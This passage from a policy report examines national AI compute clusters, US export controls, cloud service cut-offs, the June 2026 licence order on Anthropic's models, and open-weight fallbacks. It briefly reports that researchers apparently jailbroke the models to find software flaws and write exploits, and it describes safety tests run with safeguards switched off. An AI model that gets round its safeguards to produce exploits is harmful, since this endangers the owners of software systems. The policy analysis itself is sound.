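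Strict reporting rules might send some investors to Indonesia or Thailand, which compete with Malaysia for data centres. Malaysia also has little influence over how the chips in its data centres are used. It can cut a data centre's power, but it cannot order an American or Chinese company to give a Malaysian university a thousand GPUs unless it has already negotiated that right.

### Cape Town's shared cluster

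The University of Cape Town is building a cluster for researchers across Africa. CNAS lists the project as still in development and reports a grant of 71 million rand, or about $4.2 million. The university hopes for about 100 users in the first year and 300 from at least five institutions by the third. The project is part of AI4D, a £58 million partnership for AI in developing countries.

The university has not disclosed which chips it will use. The entire grant would buy about 170 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 70 newer chips at the amount Mistral borrowed per chip for its French data centre. The grant must also cover large amounts of storage, so the university may buy fewer.

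With 100 users, that might be about one chip each. One chip is enough to fine-tune a small model or analyse medical images, but the whole cluster would take years to train a model like Apertus. Researchers could use it without the credit card and dollar budget they would need to rent time from a foreign cloud company.

South Africa has much more commercial capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate cloud regions there but do not publish how many AI chips these contain. Cassava Technologies, a London-based company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in the country. That would be at least 17 times as many as the Cape Town cluster is likely to have.

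### If the foreign partners withdrew

If American companies stopped providing chips, cloud services and models to all four countries, each government could still download an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, but would need somewhere to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each copy. The table shows the maximum number of copies that each country's public machines could run if their chips were suitable and did nothing else.

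| | AI chips in public machines | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (Isambard-AI) | About 5,400 | 85 |
| Switzerland (Alps) | About 10,750 | 168 |
| Malaysia | No comparable public machine | – |
| South Africa (Cape Town, planned) | Perhaps 70–170 | 1 or 2 |

Each copy of a model can serve many people at once, so Britain could keep an AI service running for its ministries and hospitals. But Isambard-AI is nearly full, and the government would have to stop cancer and Alzheimer's research there to make room. British businesses would still lose most of their cloud services. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store open-weight models in advance and regularly practise switching to them, which would at least make the change quicker.

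Switzerland has about fifteen times as many public AI chips per person as Britain. Its Alps supercomputer also runs the national weather forecasts, so Switzerland could not use all of the chips for a chatbot. But it could run the Apertus language model on a small part of the machine and keep improving the model with the team that built it.

Malaysia's remaining AI capacity would depend on which companies withdrew. If only the American companies left, Alibaba and YTL could keep serving local customers with the chips they already had. The government might also seize any servers the American companies left behind, and engineers could erase them and install new software. A site with 86,000 GPUs, as many as Nvidia counted at Megaspeed, could run more than 1,300 copies of Kimi K3. But Malaysia would need to find the engineers quickly, and a seizure would alarm the Chinese companies whose services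 it still needed.

South Africa would have the least to fall back on. The Cape Town cluster uses open-source software to manage its servers and storage, so no foreign company could switch that software off. The cluster could run Apertus on a single server, but it could not support many public services, and losing foreign grants could make it hard to repair or expand. Cassava's GPUs would be a better fallback if the company had installed them and could keep operating.

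None of the four could replace its Nvidia chips with domestic ones of similar quality, so all these fallbacks would become less useful over several years. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because more spending at home would not guarantee access to American models. South Africa could still gain a lot from spending more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a computing centre able to run models for a government and its essential services costs from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Isambard-AI, at about $300 million, is near the top of that range, while the Cape Town grant would have to be several times larger to reach the bottom.

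## How supplier governments can cut off chips, cloud services and models

If the United States wanted to disrupt a national compute programme, it could cut off access to an AI model within hours, as it did in June 2026, and access to cloud services within days. Refusing to sell new chips would take years to do similar damage to a working cluster. China has comparable powers over its own companies, but other countries depend on them much less.

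### Caps and licences for new chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was the most ambitious American attempt to decide where AI compute goes. It sorted countries into three tiers, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | No cap |
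| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the UAE | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with some exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

Buyers in the middle tier could still import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. A company that met strict security requirements and showed that it was reducing its reliance on Chinese suppliers could apply for much more, up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could also build in the middle tier under a separate authorisation, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

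India's subsidised pool of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents could have used up most of the country's cap. However, American cloud companies own nearly a quarter of those chips and might have imported them under their own authorisation. The first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus could hold four times the cap, so G42 would have needed the larger allowance, which was about 270,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2026.

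The cap limited the total performance of a country's chips to that of 50,000 H100s, which is equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. CSIS argues that these lower numbers make the cap less generous than it looked, but a country that bought fewer, faster chips would have had the same computing power. The cap would have become restrictive mainly because of growth elsewhere. It was about 0.25 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and would be about 0.02 per cent at the end of 2027 if the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

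Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had given them at least 120 days to prepare. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

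#### The rules in late 2026

The regulation that ended the Diffusion Rule also introduced new controls, aimed mainly at keeping computing power from Chinese companies. Chips for China and several other groups of countries already needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It set no cap for these countries, but it can refuse any application.

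Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. In Malaysia, this gives Amazon an advantage over the local operator YTL. A rule meant to stop smuggling to China may therefore increase the share of Malaysia's compute that American companies operate.

China can buy some American chips under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set conditions for these licences. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers, and the seller must not divert factory capacity from American orders.

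The US government also promotes exports. Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, it backs packages in which American companies sell chips, cloud services and models together. A government that bought a whole package might get a working system sooner, but Washington could then cut it off from any of the three.

A worldwide chip shortage has made refusals more powerful. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC, which makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, has sold its capacity for the newest generation through 2028. In March 2026, uncertainty over the rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so Nvidia moved the factory capacity to its Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. While other buyers are waiting, the United States can refuse a country's order at little cost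 to Nvidia.

### Chips that are already installed

If a supplier government blocks new chip sales to a country, the chips already there keep running. The country's share of the world's AI compute would shrink quickly, but a cluster that handled a million questions a day for a health service could still handle that many. The answers might even improve, because the operator could download newer open-weight models that fit on the same chips.

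Failures would gradually reduce the cluster's capacity. If 5 per cent of the chips broke down each year and the operator could not replace them, 77 per cent would still work after five years (0.95<sup>5</sup>). Engineers could repair some servers with memory, power supplies and network parts from broken ones. Failures would disrupt training before inference, because one failed chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands, while a chatbot can send its next request to another server.

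Software would be a more immediate problem. Nvidia's chips need its drivers and programming tools, and US controls can cover software and technology associated with advanced chips as well as the chips. If the US government stopped updates, the installed versions would keep working, but the operator could not count on Nvidia to fix newly discovered security flaws. Some new models might also need a later version. A well-staffed operator could probably manage for a year or more, but one that relied on Nvidia's engineers might struggle within weeks.

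None of this would let the US government switch off a chip remotely. The chip or its software would have to respond to an outside command, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches. A later update could add one, but an operator that controlled its own servers could decline to install the update.

#### Location checks

CNAS recommends location verification to prevent smuggling, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require it for advanced chips. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't prove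 that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

This kind of check reports a chip's location but cannot stop the chip from working. A government could, however, require future chips to shut down unless they regularly received a new certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could then disable a cluster in another country by withholding them. Host states therefore have reason to distinguish between the two designs.

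#### Controls on who uses the chips

The November 2026 rule regulates the use of chips that are already installed. Data centres need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across connected data centres.

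This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, which is enough to fine-tune large models or serve many users, but only about half the number SK Telecom used to train A.X K1.

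The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. If a company in Johor imported 5,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and later rented 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would need an American licence for the rental, even though the chips never moved. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

American officials cannot shut down an installed cluster, but they can refuse future chips to an operator that ignores the rule. The bureau has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule could therefore change how a cluster is used within months, if the operator expects to need American chips again.

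### Orders to cloud operators

The US government can give orders to American companies operating abroad, so it can have a customer cut off from an American company's servers in Frankfurt without involving anyone in Germany. A US agency sends the order to the company's head office, where lawyers work out which accounts it covers. Staff then suspend those accounts in the system that approves logins and requests. The servers in Frankfurt start rejecting the customer's requests, but the chips stay on, and the company can rent them to someone else the same day.

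Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54 per cent on American territory to the 48 per cent of the remainder that American companies operate, by investment value (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). They expect Washington would often have to negotiate with host governments before using this authority.

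#### Laws on data and laws on service

The best-known American law in this area, the CLOUD Act of 2018, concerns access to data. It requires American cloud companies to hand over data under their control wherever they store it, although they can challenge a demand in court. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering a dispute over a 2013 warrant for e-mails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland.

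China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese cloud company would have much less chance of resisting in court.

US officials would use sanctions or export controls to shut off a service, since the CLOUD Act does not give them this power. Under sanctions law, the president can forbid American companies to provide services to a named person or organisation. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft e-mail after being sanctioned in this way.

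#### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A US company can also cut off services because of another government's sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended e-mail and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it because Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns 49 per cent of it. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for the licences in full and neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month.

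Nayara used ordinary office software, but Microsoft could suspend an AI customer in the same way. The case shows that a multinational operator may follow the rules of any government that can punish it. India could respond through its own courts, and the service came back quickly, but Microsoft was free to restore it. If the US government had ordered the suspension, Microsoft would have had to choose between breaking American law and defying an Indian judge.

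Customers of domestic operators and locally run sovereign clouds face less of this risk, but they can still lose access to an AI model if its developer is American.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available to the public, on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a more specialised model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone the same day.

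The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that certain transactions need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere from a previously unrestricted product.

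#### The reason and the legal basis

Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told the government that researchers could bypass the restrictions and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Schneider reports in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the trigger was apparently a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

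Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too, which led some observers to ask why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and some suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. The government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders could not easily judge.

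The letter cited two legal powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for using the second power, but finds no precedent for using it to require licences for every country.

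The order also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although a user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that officials had long held that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

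#### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after being unavailable for nineteen days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

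OpenAI received no similar order, but at the government's request it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Such informal pressure can delay foreign access to a model without creating a licence requirement that someone could challenge in court.

#### Reactions abroad

Allied governments and companies lost access to the models along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop work partway through tasks, usually with no right to compensation. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Schneider's podcast noted the oddity that US policy kept Canadians from using the models while loopholes still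 let the chips behind them go to China.

There is no public evidence that the US government meant the order to put pressure on an ally. The order was also poorly suited to that purpose, because American customers lost the models too. But the exemptions of 26 June showed that the government could restore access for chosen Americans while foreigners waited. If developers learn to verify their users' nationality reliably, a future order could cut off one country with much less harm to the United States.

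A government with its own cluster could not have kept Fable 5 running, however many chips it had, because Anthropic does not give customers the model's parameters. It could have run an open-weight model instead, but that model would probably have been weaker at the kind of work that had alarmed the Americans.

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies measured this difference in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in one test, involving 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, the strongest closed models achieved the most serious type of break-in about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. In another, the strongest closed models took over a simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one out of ten. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers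 might have seen a smaller difference. Such skills also help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

The published rules on models are looser than they were in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule had placed the parameters of the most powerful closed models under export control, and the bureau abolished that category in November 2026. But this did not remove the powers cited in the June letter, so a foreign government cannot tell from the published controls which models it might lose access to.

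### Whether China offers a second source

A country that feared American controls might buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI processor, because China makes too little of it and US controls restrict imports. The estimate allows for stockpiles, smuggled memory and slower substitutes.

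The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gives a figure of 4 per cent for 2026 and projects a fall to 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei doubles its output to four million chips. Nvidia is increasing production, and its chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the equipment it needs to move easily beyond an older generation of chipmaking.

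SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, and calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. This figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate because it counts only the silicon that does the calculations, which is of little use for large models without enough memory. Huawei's output could therefore rise quickly if China solves its memory problem.

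For now, Chinese customers want nearly all the AI chips Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company's forecast for the year is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and that factories can barely fill them.

Still, a small country does not need many chips. If the world's AI compute grows from about 20 million to 66 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 4 per cent of the increase is about 1.8 million. Huawei's output must be lower than that, since Nvidia supplies only part of the increase. Even if Huawei produces only 1 million, a public system the size of Switzerland's Alps would need about 1 per cent of its output. Beijing could equip a few friendly governments if it considered them important enough, but it could not replace Nvidia in the Gulf or India.

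Such a government would also take on new risks. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, so the government might find it harder to get Nvidia chips later. Its engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and it would depend on China for replacement chips, as it had on the United States.

Chinese open-weight models are a more practical alternative because they run on Nvidia chips that a country already owns. But Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that China might restrict future versions if, for example, attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

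### Whether using these powers drives customers away

Several critics argue that the United States weakens its own position each time it uses these controls. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that European and Asian customers responded to the June order by looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models appeal to them partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading in any case. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not be a permanent chokepoint because algorithms are becoming more efficient, enforcement is weak and the grey market is growing.

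Earlier US restrictions suggest that other countries can find ways around a supplier's controls. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, an ally, responded by building its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived an older one and China built another. A US attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software.

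Each precedent fits only part of AI. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, they can spread like encryption software. Chip factories can't spread that way, so Galileo is a better comparison for chips. It took many years and billions of euros to build, even though a few dozen satellites can serve the whole world. A country that wanted to replace Nvidia would need factories, memory and software, and have to keep improving all of them.

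CSIS made a similar argument about the Diffusion Rule. It expected middle-tier countries to accept the caps publicly while some of them jointly developed simpler chips that would be good enough for many uses. It thought American leverage over these countries would last only while switching was harder than complying, alternatives remained inefficient and China's technology developed slowly. CSIS also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, but the administration dropped it after protests from industry and allies. This suggests that customers can limit American controls by protesting, well before they have alternative suppliers.

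The evidence on whether customers are leaving American suppliers is mixed. Nearly 19 million people in South Korea were still using ChatGPT four months after the June order, and the UAE has moved closer to American suppliers. Both facts may reflect a lack of good alternatives more than trust in the US government. Chip buyers can do little to switch suppliers during a shortage, whatever they think of American policy.

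Models are what the United States can cut off fastest and also what customers can replace fastest. A company that uses Claude through a standard interface might switch to an open-weight model in days, if the weaker model is good enough for its work. Moving a ministry's files and software to another cloud could take a year or more, and replacing Nvidia's chips would take far longer. American model developers are therefore likely to lose business from orders like the one in June well before Nvidia does.

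## Whether spreading clusters checks American and Chinese dominance

American and Chinese dominance of AI can mean having the most capable models, being able to cut other countries off from AI, or setting the rules for how people use it. Clusters in other countries affect each of these differently.

National compute programmes have done little to reduce the American and Chinese lead in capability. A middle-sized country can buy enough chips for one large training run, but South Korea's best model still scored well below the best American and Chinese ones in November 2026. Chinese companies have done far more to spread advanced capabilities, by publishing their models' parameters.

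A government's ability to set rules depends more on having customers in its market than on having chips on its territory. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's data protection law influenced rules around the world, although American companies hold most of the European cloud market. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that hosting data centres adds to a government's influence, because it can more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has already invested on its territory. But Abu Dhabi, as a host, accepted American rules on who could use the chips.

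Clusters could make the most difference to the power to cut countries off.

### Four premises

The argument that spreading clusters limits this power has four premises:

1. Clusters stand in many states.
2. Those states decide what runs on them.
3. They can keep the clusters running against a supplier's wishes.
4. The capacity is large enough to matter.

If all four are true of the same clusters, a supplier state gains little from a cut-off and has less reason to threaten one. A large campus under US control and a small independent one do not together protect against a large cut-off, because the independent campus is too small to replace the lost capacity.

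#### Clusters stand in many states

Measured by the number of countries involved, the spread of clusters is increasingly a check on American and Chinese dominance. CNAS says the 67 countries in its index produce 90 per cent of economic output outside the United States and China. But many of their projects are small or unfinished, and only about thirty countries hosted public cloud AI compute in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that, as of June 2026, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less combined computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

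A supporter could fairly reply that a country doesn't need to match Indiana to look after itself, but a wide spread of locations can hide a narrow group of owners. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) draws on Lars Gjesvik's research into undersea internet cables to show how this happens. Groups of national telecoms companies owned the early fibre-optic cables, but nearly all the transatlantic ones came ashore at a few places, such as Miami and Porthcurno in Cornwall. These landing points were on American and British territory, so the two governments could exploit them.

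Since 2010, hyperscalers have laid more of the undersea cables themselves. The cables now reach more places, but a few companies own much of the network, so influence has moved from the countries where cables land to the countries where their owners are based. The same could happen with AI data centres if American companies build most of the new ones.

#### The host state decides what runs there

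A host country can require the operator to work with local companies and keep certain data within its borders, but the operator still makes most of the daily decisions. Under a 2024 agreement with Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft runs it and handles compliance. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the UAE gained computing capacity but gave up many decisions about governance and security to an American company.

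The host country also controls the electricity supply, but cutting the power to the Abu Dhabi campus would not make its American tenants provide services the country wants, such as tutoring for Emirati schools.

A government can improve its position by asking for a share of the capacity before it approves a site. When OpenAI announced a Norwegian version of Stargate in 2025, it said the partners would work to give Norwegian start-ups and scientists priority access. Such access is useful in normal times, but an American company might be unable to keep providing it if the US government ordered it to stop. Access is much more secure where the operator is domestic, as at Mistral's data centre and in South Korea's programme.

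#### The host can keep its clusters running

Domestic operators can usually do this for years, because a refusal to sell them new chips does not stop the old ones from working. The chips eventually become obsolete, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that data centres replace them every four years. But few disputes between trading partners last that long, and the American order on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks.

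More seriously, the operator may not want to defy the supplier. A Korean cloud company that expects to need thousands of Nvidia chips next year has a strong reason to obey an American request today, even if no American law applies to it. The US government already uses this kind of pressure to control which Chinese customers can rent chips abroad. Domestic control lets a government refuse, but the consequences of refusing may still be too severe.

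#### The capacity is large enough to matter

How much capacity a government needs depends on what it wants to do. A few thousand chips could run a strong open-weight model for ministries and hospitals, but they could not replace ChatGPT for 19 million Koreans or train one frontier model after another.

| | Who decides what runs | Could it run without American cooperation? | Approximate H100-equivalents |
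|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus | Mostly American tenants | Not at first | 200,000 |
| Mistral's French data centre | A French company | Yes, probably for years | 32,000 |
| South Korea's 2025 purchases | Korean companies and the science ministry | Yes, probably for years | 26,000 |
| Switzerland's Alps | A Swiss public centre | Yes, probably for years | 10,750 |

The largest cluster in the table is also the least controlled by its host. The others satisfy all four premises if the aim is to keep essential services running, but none of them is large enough to supply a whole economy or to make the United States worry about what it would lose by starting a dispute.

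### Open-weight models as a fallback

The usefulness of a domestic cluster is limited by the models it can run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, the available fallback, lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on an index of general capability, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

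A ministry that lost all its closed models that day could therefore switch to an open model about as good as the best closed one it could have rented on 1 September. For most office work, the switch might cause only minor disruption. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about four months for the length of task a model can complete. Neither comparison includes unreleased models, so the gap with the best American systems could be wider.

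The lag is also longer for hacking and defending computer systems. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model at these tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government restricted Anthropic's models in June over their hacking abilities, so open-weight substitutes would be weakest for the kind of model a country was most likely to lose.

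The best open-weight models are Chinese. A government that refused to use them could turn to Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, but Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as the best Chinese models. Dispersed clusters therefore currently offer more protection from the United States alone than from both powers together, because much of their value if access is cut off depends on Chinese companies giving models away.

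If Chinese companies stopped publishing new models and no other developer took over, a government that kept using Kimi K3.1 Pro as its fallback would be about nine months behind after half a year and more than three years behind after three years.

American policy could also restrict the supply. In July 2026, start-ups protested after reports that the United States might limit access to Chinese open-weight models, and a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta later protested too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic argued for limits. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban and decided against it. Such a ban might not bind other countries, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models anywhere. This gives governments another reason to store their own copies.

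### A cut-off in three states

Suppose the US government orders American companies to stop supplying chips, cloud services and models to three countries of similar size. The first hosts a 100-megawatt data centre run by an American company, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the second, a local company runs 10,000 Nvidia H100s and has stored a copy of the model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The third has no cluster. China and other countries are still willing to trade with all three.

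| | American-run campus | Domestic cluster and open-weight model | No cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | Local customers lose access; the state can cut the campus's power but cannot use its chips | Essential services start moving to the stored model; most businesses lose their usual tools | Offices lose American models; a few can run small models on their own computers |
| After six months | Either the two governments have settled, or the host has seized the site and is trying to run it | Public services run on the domestic cluster; businesses compete for spare capacity or rent abroad | Ministries and businesses rent from Chinese, European or Korean companies |
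| After three years | A seized campus still works at reduced capacity, but foreign companies are wary of investing | Most chips still work, but the cluster is small by world standards | The country still rents, or has a small cluster with chips from China |

#### The first day

The country with its own cluster has the advantage at first. If each copy of the model needs 64 chips, as Kimi K3 does, 10,000 chips can run 156 copies. Hospitals and tax offices could keep using AI if their staff had practised switching to that model. A bank that had built its fraud checks around Claude would still have trouble.

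The country with the campus has ten times as much computing power on its territory, but its ministries can't use it. Its government can threaten to cut off the electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Cutting the power would therefore cost the owner a lot of money, but it would not restore the host's own services.

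#### Six months

By this time the country without a cluster may have caught up. It can buy as much capacity as it can afford from a Chinese cloud company or Mistral, if they have any to spare. However, its data may be stored on servers abroad, and the US government could press operators that rely on Nvidia chips to refuse it service.

If the campus country has seized the site and its engineers have replaced the software, it now has far more usable capacity than either of the others. Such a takeover would be difficult without the operator's passwords and staff. The government might prefer to settle, especially if it hopes to attract other foreign companies.

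The domestic cluster can train models in addition to running Moonshot's. If half of its chips were each as productive as SK Telecom's, they could do in about two weeks as much computation as was used to train A.X K1. The country could also adapt models to its own language and laws if it had people who knew how.

#### Three years

If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 8,600 of the 10,000 would still work three years after the cut-off began. The world's AI compute would have grown about 36-fold at its recent rate, so the cluster would matter much less internationally, but its services need not have got worse. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, if local engineers could learn the new methods, the same chips could train a model that would have needed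 about 23 times as much computation when the cut-off began.

A domestic cluster is therefore most valuable in the first weeks, before a country without one can find other suppliers. A few thousand chips held in reserve could provide much of that benefit.

The order in this scenario is also unusually severe. If the US government withdrew only certain models, as it did in June 2026, the American-run campus could keep renting out its chips, and local customers could run an open-weight model on them. The campus country might then do better than the country with the small domestic cluster.

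### Whether a large share deters a cut-off

Europe 2031 makes the stronger claim that if a continent owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, foreign governments and companies "will think twice about restricting its access" to models and infrastructure. Its more ambitious scenario gives Europe 15 per cent of world compute by 2031. Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and compare compute to oil. They suggest that a country or bloc could do real damage with even a single-digit percentage of world supply, if it could credibly take that share offline.

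This might work in two ways. Europe could have so much capacity of its own that a cut-off would do little harm, or it could threaten to shut down capacity that American companies need. The first would be more likely to work if Europeans operated the data centres, and the second if American companies did.

Suppose Europe reaches 15 per cent of the world's compute and American companies operate 48 per cent of that capacity, as in Richardson and colleagues' data. American companies in Europe would then run 7.2 per cent of the world's compute, and European companies would run the remaining 7.8 per cent. The American share would be about a tenth of everything American companies operated worldwide, and losing it during a chip shortage would hurt them.

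If European companies operated all the capacity added to reach 15 per cent, they would run 12.6 per cent of the world's compute, and Europe would be much better able to manage alone. But Europe could threaten only about 3.5 per cent of the American companies' capacity.

The threat to shut down American data centres has other weaknesses. European customers would probably be using many of the same chips and would lose their service too. American companies could move some work to other countries over the internet, which nobody can do with oil. The threat would also lose force as the chips aged, unless American companies kept sending new ones.

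The case for self-reliance is stronger. Fifteen per cent of the total forecast in Europe 2031 would be about 56 gigawatts, or 28 times what Europe should have at the end of 2026. Even half of that under European control would be a far better fallback than any current programme offers. But Europe would have to buy most of the chips from American companies, and an American government that wanted to keep its power to cut Europe off could block the sales. Much of the additional capacity would also open only in 2030 or 2031.

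The June 2026 order is weak evidence about deterrence, because it was apparently not aimed at any ally. No supplier has yet had to decide whether to cut off a country with a tenth of the world's compute.

### Managing dependence instead of ending it

Most researchers recommend something more modest than self-sufficiency. Tanner and colleagues, writing for Brookings and the Brussels think tank CEPS, propose "managed interdependence", in which a government examines each layer of the AI industry, from minerals and electricity to models and applications, and asks four questions. Would a disruption there stop everything else? Can policy improve the country's position within three to five years? Are there other suppliers? If not, can contracts or technical design reduce the risk?

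For many countries this would favour spending on applications, data and alternative cloud companies over trying to design a rival to Nvidia's chips. That is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it is less reassuring in a dispute with Washington, because the US government can stop both Amazon and Microsoft from serving a ministry that divides its work between them. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that contractual safeguards are limited under geopolitical stress.

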